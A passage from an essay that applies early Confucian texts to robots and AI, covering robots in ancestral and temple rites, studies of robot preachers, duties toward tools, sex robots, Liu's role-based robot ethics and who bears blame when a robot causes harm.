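Wong admits that he can't yet say what should happen when a new technology makes the old rituals inapplicable. Rites change, but he offers no method for deciding which changes to accept. The family would therefore have to decide about the robot themselves, and they already disagree about it.

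### Robots with roles

In *Confucian Robot Ethics*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) look for a place for robots in the relationships that Confucians think make someone a person. They quote a magazine interview in which Wong went further than in his articles. He said that in Confucianism one has to achieve personhood, so people can attribute it to robots that play ethically relevant roles and carry out duties as humans do. Zhu and colleagues are more cautious about whether robots qualify, but argue that designers should give a robot moral responsibilities that fit its role.

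They build on three principles by the philosopher JeeLoo Liu. Above all, a robot must fulfil its assigned role. When it has other options, it should not do to people what they would most dislike. It must also help people improve morally, unless this would break one of the other two principles, and it must refuse to help with projects that would bring out the worst in them.

Early Confucians recognised five main relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, elder and younger, and friend and friend. Zhu and colleagues suggest that designers draw up a similar list for people and robots, which might include supervisor and subordinate, owner and owned, expert and novice, teammates, and friends. A Confucian friend has a duty to object when a friend does wrong, so a robot friend should speak up more readily than a robot that is only property.

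Their list doesn't include any relationship by descent, the kind that matters most in an ancestral hall. Of the relationships they mention, "owner and owned" best describes the family's robot.

In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared ways for a robot to refuse an improper request. A robot instructor asked to help with cheating might appeal to a rule by replying "Wouldn't that be cheating?", or appeal to its role by asking whether a good instructor would do that. In preliminary results, people thought that a robot that appealed to its role was better at fulfilling it. The Confucian reason for trying this method was to improve the people themselves, but Zhu and colleagues found no evidence that it made them more mindful or reflective. They suspected that they had not allowed enough for culture, context and time, and planned further experiments.

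A robot could also make people worse at their own roles. Zhu (2023), in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes judging an AI system partly by whether it helps people meet their obligations to one another. His example is a robot that works with autistic children, which may seem so knowledgeable that parents and medical staff feel less obliged to follow the child's treatment themselves. Similarly, if a robot in the ancestral hall keeps track of the date of a grandfather's death, the grandson may no longer need to remember it.

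### Robot preachers

Experiments in Asian temples give some idea of how worshippers react to robots. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies, the first at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto. Mindar, a robot that looks like the Buddhist deity of mercy, has preached there since 2019. It gives the same 25-minute sermon every time, with audiovisual effects, and a human preacher works in the building next door. Researchers surveyed 398 visitors as they left one building or the other, paid each 1,000 yen and invited them to donate some of it to the temple. Visitors who had heard the human preacher were more likely to donate (80%) than those who had heard Mindar (68%). Visitors also rated the human as more credible, by 3.51 to 3.12 on a five-point scale.

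The researchers could not assign visitors to a preacher, and the two groups already differed. Only 39% of Mindar's listeners believed in God, compared with 62% of the human preacher's, and fewer of them had already donated that day. The difference in giving remained after the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier donations, but the two preachers also gave different sermons.

A study at a Taoist temple in Singapore avoided most of these problems. Over two weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each day a robot or a human preacher, with both giving the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching*. Of the 239 visitors who took part, those who heard the robot donated less than those who heard the human. They were also slightly less willing to hand out flyers for the temple or pass on the sermon's message. On five-point scales, visitors rated the robot 1.15 points less credible than the human preacher,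 and the temple 0.80 points less credible on days when it used the robot. Because the researchers randomised days rather than visitors, anything unusual about a few of the days could have affected the results.

In the third study, 274 Christians in the United States read the same sermon online. Some believed a preacher had written it, and others believed an AI program had. They imagined hearing it at their own church and rated how committed to their religion they would feel. Commitment averaged 6.41 out of 10 for those who believed a preacher had written the sermon and 5.41 for the others. Readers thought the program had much less of a mind than the preacher, and statistical analysis suggested that this made it seem less credible and less likeable, which in turn lowered their commitment.

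Jackson and colleagues explain the results by what believers risk or give up for their beliefs. Someone who says that a blue mushroom is safe becomes more convincing by eating it. A celibate priest has given up something for his faith, whereas a robot has nothing to give up. Early Confucian sacrifice also required people to give something up, though the studies don't discuss this. A descendant who fasted for three days before the rite showed his relatives that he took it seriously. Going without charging for three days would not convince anyone that a robot did.

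These studies are only indirect evidence about Confucian rites, because none of the participants was at a Confucian ceremony and listening to a sermon is different from making an offering. The researchers measured giving, flyers and stated commitment, and left for future research the question of whether people think a ritual is less successful when machines take part. Opinions may also have changed since 2023, now that so many people talk to AI systems every day. Still, the Singapore temple itself lost credibility, which is a warning to any family or temple that expects a robot to reflect well on it.

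### Robots at Confucian temples

There seems to be no published account of a robot performing any part of a rite at a Confucian temple. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because temples in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also hold such rites, and a small local ceremony could easily go unreported.

People performed all the reported parts of the largest ceremony of 2026, held in Qufu. Dazhong Daily's *丙午年公祭孔子大典在曲阜孔庙举行* (2026) reports that after the dance, guests laid baskets of flowers, singers chanted from the *Analects*, and about 1,300 people bowed together. The governor of Shandong read the sacrificial text, which a professor of Chinese literature had written. After the rite, 200 university students recited a pledge in the side galleries. AI appeared only in the online version, which also offered a quiz and a certificate of participation.

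Two robots linked to Confucius have appeared in publicity and at an exhibition, but neither took part in the ceremony by making or receiving an offering. Lightning News's *当孔子遇上机器狗 尼山燃唱古今* (2026) promoted a forum in Qufu, one of whose themes was AI and "great harmony", with a video in which Confucius meets a robot dog. China Daily's *Taicang's lifelike humanoid robots bring history to life at World Robot Conference* (2025), an advertising feature, describes a humanoid "Confucius" with silicone skin and a highly mobile face that recited classical poems to crowds in Beijing.

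### Officiating, assisting and replacing someone absent

A robot should not officiate at the family's sacrifice, if only because it is not a descendant. Confucius says that sacrificing to spirits who are not one's own is flattery (2.24). The family's grandfather is not the robot's ancestor, and the robot has no ancestors of its own.

A public rite for Confucius is different because people of any descent may honour him, but a robot would still need reverence. The sacrificial text read at Qufu in 2026 states that those present have come with sincere hearts. The governor could say this for himself and the other guests. If a robot said it, it would be speaking only for the guests, much as a loudspeaker does. If a robot one day met the functionalist's standard, Confucians who accept functionalism would have no obvious reason to keep it from officiating at this kind of rite. Correct behaviour during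 a ceremony would not be enough to show that it met the standard.

Letting a robot assist is much easier to justify. On his deathbed, Confucius's disciple Zengzi told a nobleman to attend to his own bearing, expression and speech, and to leave the sacrificial dishes to the officials in charge of them (8.4). So even a committed ritualist could treat some of the work as routine. In the *Book of Rites*, the Ji family's sacrifices used to begin before dawn and continue by torchlight, until even reverent people were exhausted and the attendants leaned against things, which was very disrespectful. When the disciple Zilu helped run one, he had people pass the dishes along at the door and the steps. The sacrifice began at daybreak and finished in good time, and Confucius praised Zilu's understanding of ritual.

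The attendants in this story could be irreverent, so they were more than equipment. But Zilu made the rite more reverent by lightening the work, and a robot could do the same. If it carries the heavy jars, the grandmother's brother can stand up straight for the final bow. The robot should hand the cup to a relative before the offering so that a family member presents the wine.

Replacing an absent descendant is the hardest case, because early Confucians allowed substitutes. *Ji Tong* says that the exemplary person must attend a sacrifice himself, but may send someone else if he has a good reason. It adds that the meaning survives because the exemplary person understands it. In another chapter of the *Book of Rites*, Confucius says that when the eldest son is living in another state, a younger brother makes the offering, and the prayer states that he is doing it on the eldest son's behalf.

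The younger brother was a son of the same father and could revere him himself, so there was a sincere worshipper in the hall even though the eldest son was away. If a grandson working abroad sent a robot to stand in for him, there would be no sincere worshipper unless other relatives came. Those relatives could make the offering and mention the grandson in the prayer, so the robot would not need to bow.

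The robot could be more useful as a way for an absent worshipper to attend. He could watch live through its cameras from another time zone and move its arms himself to raise the cup. The reverence would then be his, and the robot would be a tool. Confucians could reasonably disagree about whether this counts as being present. But if he schedules the bow in advance and does not join the rite, then by *Analects* 3.12 it is clearly as if he had not sacrificed.

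## If a robot is only a tool

Early Confucians did not think that people could do whatever they liked with a tool, or that the tool was at fault if it hurt somebody. If the grandson is right that the robot in the family's hall is only a tool, the same might apply to it. But early Confucians were thinking of chisels, carriages and swords, so extending their views to robots is an inference, although a few modern writers have made it in print.

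### What the owner of a tool has to do

In *Analects* 15.10, Zigong asks about humaneness, and Confucius tells him that a craftsman who wants to do his work well must first sharpen his tools. In Eno's translation, Confucius then advises him to serve the worthy officials of whatever state he lives in and to befriend its humane gentlemen. Sharp tools are only an analogy for good company here, but Confucius still assumes that people keep their tools in order, and that they do so for the sake of the work rather than for the tools' benefit.

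For a household robot, this means charging the battery, wiping the cameras and repairing a loose grip before the robot carries anything hot. The family owes this to the people who rely on the robot, such as a great-uncle who takes its arm on the stairs. They have no duty to keep it switched on, just as a craftsman has no duty to keep his chisels out at night, and switching it off is sometimes the safest thing to do. Switching it off while the great-uncle was leaning on it would wrong him rather than the robot. 15.10 also gives the family no reason to pay the robot, let it rest or tell it the truth. Anyone who thinks they owe it these things has to show that it has interests, which would make it more than a tool.

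When the stables burned down, Confucius asked about the people and not about the horses (Analects 10.17, or 10.14 in Eno's numbering). Zhu Xi explained that Confucius did care about the horses but was too worried about the people to ask about them. An old alternative punctuation has him ask about the people, hear that they are safe, and then ask about the horses. On either reading people come first, even though horses were expensive and can suffer. A robot that is only a tool may be expensive, but it can't suffer, so it has a weaker claim than the horses. In a house fire, the family could send it in to rescue a pet, but they shouldn't risk a person's life to retrieve it.

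Mencius expected people to use tools with restraint. He told King Hui of Liang to keep fine-meshed nets out of the ponds and to allow axes in the forests only in the proper season, so that people would have enough fish and timber (1A3). This restraint was meant to protect the people, not the tools. The modern equivalent would be to limit the metals and electricity that robots use up.

Xunzi was happy for people to depend on tools. In his first chapter, excerpted in *Hsun Tzu / Xunzi Quotes*, he says that someone in a carriage can travel far without being a fast walker, and someone in a boat can cross a river without being able to swim. Exemplary people, he says, are born like everyone else but are good at making use of things. In the second chapter he warns, in Eric Hutton's translation *Xunzi*, "The gentleman makes things his servants. The petty man is servant to things." The "things" here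 are mainly wealth and rank, which Xunzi thinks matter little to someone with cultivated intentions. But a person can also become the servant of a machine, for example by rescheduling the family sacrifice around its software updates.

Qiu and Cheng (2025), in *Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots?*, apply this contrast to household robots. They approve of robots that clean, wash dishes and help with routine care of old people. They object when a couple puts all the time saved into competing harder at work, or when grown children buy a robot to talk to their father and then visit him less. In their clearest example, having a robot lift an elderly mother is a proper use of a thing, but programming it to chat like a devoted son so that her real son needn't visit violates filial piety.

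The example is persuasive because it depends on what the son stops doing. Some of their other demands are too strict. They say that a household robot brings no benefit unless the family consciously devotes the time it saves to relationships, but a daughter who spends that time asleep has hardly become a servant to the machine. They also want children to keep performing the core acts of care themselves, and lifting a parent may sometimes be one of those acts. A strong son might express more by lifting his mother than by talking to her.

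### Sex robots and partners

One recent dispute about robots as tools concerns sex robots. In his 2024 book *Contemporary Medicine and Confucian Thought*, the bioethicist Fan Ruiping argues that a sex robot cannot be a perfect partner and that people shouldn't regard it as one. *Sexual tools rather than perfect partners* (Xu 2024) defends this view against three objections. Fan and Xu both accept that the robot is a tool and ask what people may do with it.

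In Xu's account of Fan's position, Confucians regard sexual desire as part of our animal nature and neither right nor wrong in itself. They care much more about the relationship between husband and wife, one of the five main human relationships. A sex robot used as a tool may therefore satisfy a legitimate need, but not if it makes the user unwilling to live with another person. Fan sympathises with disabled old people who might want such a robot, but adds that a good society would give them chances to meet real partners instead of leaving them with machines.

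One objection is that future robots will also cook, drive, clean and listen to their owners' troubles, so it's hard to say what they would lack that a perfect partner has. Xu replies that these are all functions, and that adding functions only makes a better tool. Partners need trust, respect and tolerance. A robot has to come when its owner calls and put up with any mood, and Xu thinks this is its appeal, because the owner need not care about its welfare. Confucians hold that people acquire virtues by dealing with parents, siblings and spouses. A husband who treats his wife with the courtesy due to a guest is practising reverence, which he can't easily learn from something that accepts whatever he does.

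This reply depends on the robot's obedience, but manufacturers could sell one that argues back. Xu would then have to say that arguing is another function that the owner chose and can turn off. That seems right if the owner can adjust this behavior. It would be less convincing if the owner could neither predict nor remove the robot's refusals, though few people would buy a sex robot like that.

The philosopher Fang Xudong drew a very different conclusion from the idea that robots are things. According to Qiu and Cheng, he argued in a 2024 article that the Confucian virtues of a wife are gentleness, obedience and loyalty, and that engineers could program these into a robot. Because a robot is an object, demanding obedience from it wouldn't oppress a woman. Qiu and Cheng answer that Fang looks at marriage only from the husband's side and gets the early Confucians wrong. In the *Book of Rites*,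 Confucius tells Duke Ai that the wise kings of old respected their wives and sons. If they're right about the history, the robot Fang describes is closer to an ideal servant than to a wife as the early Confucians understood the role.

Qiu and Cheng also accuse users of self-deception, since a man who loves a companion robot has to think of it both as somebody who returns his love and as a thing to which he owes nothing. This goes too far as a general charge, because people cry over characters in novels without being confused about whether the characters exist. Readers don't treat those characters as partners, though, so the charge is fairer against someone who turns down human partners because he believes he already has one.

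Xu's second objector asks how anyone could avoid becoming addicted to such an accommodating machine. Xu recommends building warnings into the product and creating more opportunities to meet people, but these may not be enough against a machine designed to be irresistible. A third objector argues that since Confucians lived with concubinage for centuries, they should easily accept a mere tool in a marriage. Xu replies that the classics never clearly endorsed concubinage, that Zhu Xi favoured one husband and one wife, and that Confucians today accept monogamy.

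Xu then concedes that, because spouses reserve certain needs for each other, a robot in everyday use would almost inevitably act as a third party in the marriage, although it might help a couple if one of them were too ill for sex. The grandson's claim that the robot is "only a tool" offers little reassurance here, because something can damage a marriage without being a person, as gambling can. For Xu, whether a couple may use the robot depends on how it affects their relationship.

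Weng Ruoyu, another contributor to the debate whom Xu discusses, cites Confucius's curse on the inventor of tomb figures and argues that giving a sex robot human form offends human dignity. The curse applies more strongly here than it would to most household humanoids, because the maker of a sex robot copies a human body in order to put it at a buyer's disposal. Unlike Fan and Xu, Weng would have to condemn the robot even if it saved a marriage.

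Kim and Strudler, who prefer to give robots obligations rather than rights, treat sex with a robot as a joint activity in which both sides have roles. They write that neither the manufacturer nor the customer fully determines what a good life for the robot would be, and that society should ask what the robot's purpose is. But they also make a robot's good life depend, for now, on human purposes. Their view therefore protects the robot only as far as society disapproves of what the customer wants, and Xu can ask for the same protection while calling the robot a tool.

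### Saying "please" to a tool

The aunt might accept that the robot is a tool and still make the youngest child say "please" to it. Elder mentions that many parents have asked for "politeness modes" on voice assistants like Alexa because they don't want their children to get used to barking orders. Elder's objection to politeness as a mere exercise applies here too, because a child who thinks of the robot as equipment isn't learning consideration for others.

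Elder compares social robots with music, which Confucius valued for training the emotions. Mencius describes people who take such joy in music that they start dancing without knowing it (4A27). Someone who listened only to improve his character would probably miss the joy, and therefore some of the improvement. But music can also be overused. When Confucius found a small town full of music, he joked about using an ox-cleaver to kill a chicken (17.4), and Elder takes this as a caution against relying on robots for all of moral education.

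The difficulty is real, but it doesn't make the aunt's rule pointless. A parent's reason for teaching a habit can differ from the child's reason for following it. Most children first say "please" to get a biscuit and come to mean it later. Xunzi's theory of ritual assumes that people can start with the outward form. Elder's point is a stronger objection to an adult thanking the robot while reminding himself that nobody is there, because he is practising indifference along with the words.

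Whether being rude to machines makes people ruder to each other is an empirical question. Elder cites a magazine essay by Rachel Withers, who won't date men who yell at Alexa. Withers may well be right to avoid them, but a man's yelling could reveal a bad temper without making it worse. If yelling does worsen his temper, the family has a reason to be polite to the robot that doesn't depend on the robot's feelings.

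### Blaming the weapon

In *Mencius* 1A3, King Hui of Liang is proud of his famine relief. When the harvest fails in one part of his state, he moves people out and grain in, and he wants to know why his population isn't growing. Mencius replies that the king lets dogs and pigs eat food meant for people, doesn't open the granaries when people are starving on the roads, and blames the bad year when they die. Mencius asks how this differs from stabbing a man to death and blaming the weapon.

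Suppose the robot scalds a cousin while carrying a pot of soup into the hall at the next sacrifice. The people responsible could not excuse themselves by blaming the robot. If the grandson was operating it and ordered it to run through the crowd, he is in much the same position as the man with the weapon. The aunt, who owns the robot, would be at fault if she had ignored a notice that its grip was failing. If the manufacturer's managers knew about the problem and sold the robot anyway, they did wrong before it reached the house.

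They could point at one another, though. In *Mencius* 2B4, a local official named Kong Juxin tries something similar. Mencius tells him that the old and weak in his district have died in ditches during the famine years, and Kong says this was beyond his power. Mencius asks whether a man who takes charge of someone else's cattle and sheep, and can't find pasture for them, should return them or watch them die. Kong admits he is at fault. When Mencius tells the king of Qi, the king says the fault is his own.

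Kong was still to blame after the king accepted blame too. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer's guilt wouldn't excuse the aunt for ignoring the notice. An owner who can't keep a robot safe can stop using it, just as the herdsman could give the animals back.

### When the machine chose the means

The case is harder when nobody gave a bad order. The grandson asks the robot to serve the soup while it's hot. The robot works out that the quickest way to the table is between two small children, swerves when one of them moves, and scalds the cousin. Machines that work out for themselves how to carry out an order already exist, as the tests of language models controlling a humanoid showed. The grandson can fairly say that he is nothing like a man who stabs someone with a sword, because a sword doesn't plan a route.

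But the king hadn't stabbed anyone either. He blamed the harvest, which he did not control, and Mencius rejected the excuse because the king controlled the granaries. Responsibility in 1A3 depends on what a person could have done, so the comparison still holds when the machine chooses how to act. The grandson could have kept the children back, and the engineers could have made the robot slow down whenever it carried hot liquid near people.

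*Analects* 16.1 is a closer parallel because it involves an animal that moves by itself. The powerful Ji family plans to attack a small territory called Zhuanyu. Ran You and Zilu, the two disciples who Confucius elsewhere said merely fill a post, serve the family and tell him that the attack is their master's wish, not theirs. Confucius asks what use a blind man's attendant is if he can't steady him. He then asks who is to blame when a tiger or a rhinoceros escapes from its cage. The obvious answer is the keeper, even though the tiger chose its own victim.

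The keeper is to blame because everybody knows that tigers are dangerous. It would be much harder to blame the family and the engineers if they had tested the robot carefully and it still did something no one could have expected. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The gap is smaller than it looks, because somebody decided to let an unpredictable machine carry boiling soup among children. Some injuries would still be nobody's fault. Even then, a Confucian could say that the aunt, as the host, should apologise and help the cousin get treatment, because a host has duties to an injured guest whether or not she caused the injury.

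Chinese officials have taken a similar view of human responsibility. Di Toro quotes the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which a government expert committee issued in 2021. It states that "humans are the ultimately responsible entities" and calls for awareness of responsibility at every stage of an AI system's life cycle. An official report of 2019 had already called for clear accountability throughout the process and for authority and responsibility to match. In 2022 the foreign ministry published a position paper that calls for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable and asks all governments to consider worst-case scenarios.

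Di Toro treats these documents as "soft law", statements of values and principles rather than binding regulations. A court couldn't work out from the sentence about humans how to divide the cousin's medical bill. The demand that responsibility match authority is more helpful. A company that can change the robot's behaviour overnight has more control over how the robot walks than the aunt, so the company should answer for more of what happens when it walks badly.

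### Liu's robots with roles

Some Confucians think that a well-designed robot could itself bear responsibility. Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, argues that robots with the right moral codes would qualify as "moral agents, albeit artificial". She says robots can't have the innate moral feelings that Mencius attributed to people, but engineers can give them principles and let them learn from experience.

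Liu proposes seven rules, including the three principles that Zhu and colleagues build on. The first is that a robot must fulfil its assigned role. She bases it on loyalty (*zhong* 忠), which she understands as loyalty to one's role and its duties, not to a superior. In *Analects* 8.14 Confucius says that someone who doesn't hold an office should not meddle in its business. Liu thinks this suits AI particularly, because a potentially very powerful machine ought to have a limited job. A care robot should look after its patient without judging whether the patient's life is worth living.

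The rule against doing what people would most dislike is harder to apply, because a robot has no wishes of its own to help it work out what others want. Liu would give it a scale of human preferences and let it learn. Four other rules require it to be trustworthy, flexible in judging situations, humble and respectful. She leaves out filial piety because a robot with a special devotion to its designer could be a great danger to everyone else.

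Liu tests the rules on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. If the robot is the driver or a railway supervisor, its role requires it to pull the lever, but a robot that is just passing by should do nothing. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge. Liu's robots would never do that, whatever their role.

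Tying action to roles has advantages. People can know in advance which robot is supposed to act, and a delivery robot won't take over the railway. Liu contrasts this approach with Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may neither injure a human being nor let one come to harm through inaction. Alan Winfield and colleagues built a robot to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. When two were in danger, it wavered in nearly half the trials and saved neither. Liu's first rule wouldn't obviously have helped, though, because the robot's role was already clear and it couldn't choose between two people it had the same duty to rescue.

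Liu's rules also need to cover roles that are themselves wrong, which she doesn't discuss. A landlord might assign a robot to frighten tenants out of their homes. Her seventh rule forbids a robot to help with wrongdoing, so it should refuse. But she also writes that a robot's primary duty is to its role and that no other decision may violate that duty. If the role takes priority even here, the robot resembles the ministers who merely fill a post. If the seventh rule takes priority, the robot has something like the independence of a great minister, and Liu's case for calling it an agent is much stronger.

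Liu's driverless car shows how much depends on who defines the role. The car's duty is to its driver, so it must not hit a tree to save a school bus. Liu cites a survey in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save more lives, but preferred to own one that would protect them. This preference suggests that cars following her rule would sell well, but it is weak support for a claim about what the car should do. She also concludes that her rules would prevent machines from deliberately sacrificing anyone for a greater good, but her robot trolley driver does this when it pulls the lever.

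She also objects that machines built on Immanuel Kant's ethics obey their programmers and lack the free will that Kant requires of a moral agent, but her own robots obey their programmers too. She can answer that Confucians never made free will in Kant's sense a condition of agency, but then she needs to say what they do require. On one reading of the saying that the exemplary person is not a vessel, filling a role assigned by others is what a vessel does.

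Even if Liu is right, that does not excuse the aunt. Ran You was certainly a moral agent, and Confucius blamed him for the planned attack without clearing his master. If the soup-carrying robot is an agent of some kind, the cousin may be able to complain to it as well. The robot could usefully apologise and take a different route next time, but the aunt would still have ignored the notice about its grip.

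### A warehouse system that gives orders

Kim and Strudler consider the objection that their account makes robots mere instruments. If a robot exists to serve human goals and only humans have authority, it seems pointless to talk of respecting its moral status. They reply that Confucian authority depends on worthiness, not birth, and that a worthy leader is competent and committed to creating value for everyone involved. A robot that met this standard could therefore rank above people.

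Their example is an Amazon warehouse in which a robot directs how workers move packages. They describe the robot as competent and committed to the purpose of the work, which includes efficiency. The robot is obliged to use its authority properly, and the workers are obliged to follow. If the robot's authority becomes illegitimate, people should be encouraged to object to the robot. Where humans are in charge, designers should make sure that robots can object to them.

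This is partly right. When two aircraft are about to collide, pilots must follow their onboard collision-avoidance system even if an air traffic controller tells them the opposite. The system has better information at that moment, and being human doesn't alone entitle the controller to obedience.

Yet pilots obey the collision-avoidance system and nobody doubts that it is a tool, so an instrument can give orders. Ran You had authority over the people whose taxes he collected for the Ji family, and he used it to make the family even richer. Confucius disowned him and told the other disciples to sound the drums and drive him away (11.17). A company can likewise use a robot to direct its workers, so the robot's authority doesn't answer the objection that people are using it as a means.

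Commitment is harder to establish than competence. A system that speeds up the line until the packers hurt their backs may create value for customers and shareholders, but it would lose its authority by Kim and Strudler's standard, which requires value for all parties. The packers could object to the robot, as Kim and Strudler recommend, but this would help only if the robot could slow the line or pass the complaint to a manager who would.

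Xunzi would have doubted that a system could govern well by itself. In his chapter on the way of a ruler, he says that there are people who create order but no laws that do. His example is the archer Yi, whose methods survived him, though not every generation has an archer as good. Laws can't stand alone, he argues, and someone who has learned their details without understanding their purpose won't know what to do when circumstances change. Xunzi was discussing government, so applying his argument to robots is also an inference. The argument fits a fixed scheduling program well but a language model less well, because a language model can explain what a rule is for and adapt it to a case that the people who wrote it never considered.

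Xunzi also says that a wise ruler hurries to find the right person, while a foolish one hurries to secure power. A company that replaces its supervisors with a system still needs someone with the authority to overrule it and the character to do so. Otherwise its managers may end up as servants to things in Xunzi's sense, unable to give a worker a longer break because the schedule doesn't allow it. If a packer then collapses and a manager explains that the system set the pace, he is making the same excuse as the king who blamed the harvest when speaking to Mencius, except that the manager's company chose to buy the system.
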